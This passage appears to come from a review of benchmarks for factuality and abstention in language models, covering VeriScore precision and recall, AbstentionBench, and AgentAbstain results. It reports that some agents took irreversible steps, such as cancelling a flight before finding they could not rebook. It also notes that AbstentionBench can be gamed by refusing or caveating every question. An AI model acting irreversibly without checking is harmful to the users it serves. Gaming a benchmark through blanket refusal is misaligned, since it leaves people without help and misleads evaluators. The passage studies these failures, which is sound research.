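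Amatya and colleagues saw a similar weakness in VeriScore, a related measure that checks claims against web searches. On biographies, FAITH had the highest share of supported claims, 37.4 percent compared with 35.1 percent for the original model. But its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, while the original model's contained 12. One remedy is to combine precision with a measure of recall. If an answer makes T claims and S have support, then

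precision = S/T, and recall = the smaller of S/K and 1

where K is the number of supported claims expected from a full answer. Their harmonic mean is the score. With K set at 20, an answer with one claim, which is supported, has perfect precision but scores only 0.10. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 27 scores 0.51.

Claims that are supported but irrelevant to the request can still raise this score. For each of the methods that wrote at length, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained such claims. The choice of evidence mattered even more. Checking the claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web searches lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. A claim that the chosen source doesn't support is therefore not necessarily false.

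AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give and states the prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The benchmark counts caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a model could score 100 percent by declining every question or by adding a caveat to every answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, which falls when a model abstains needlessly. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, so a gain of a few points could come from a change in phrasing that the judge happens to recognize.

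### Evidence on current models

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from. RefusalBench covers models up to Claude 4.

The more recent *AgentAbstain* tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50 percent. Some agents took an irreversible step before noticing the problem, such as cancelling a flight and only then reporting that they couldn't book another. As Liu and colleagues found, a model's ability to complete tasks was a poor predictor of its ability to abstain.

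These results show that models from the first half of 2026 still often act when they should abstain. The study compared models, not interventions, so it doesn't show whether logit biasing or attention masking would help. It also tested actions with tools, where a model can discover a problem halfway through, so the rates don't carry over to factual questions. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.5, which came before the GPT-6 models.
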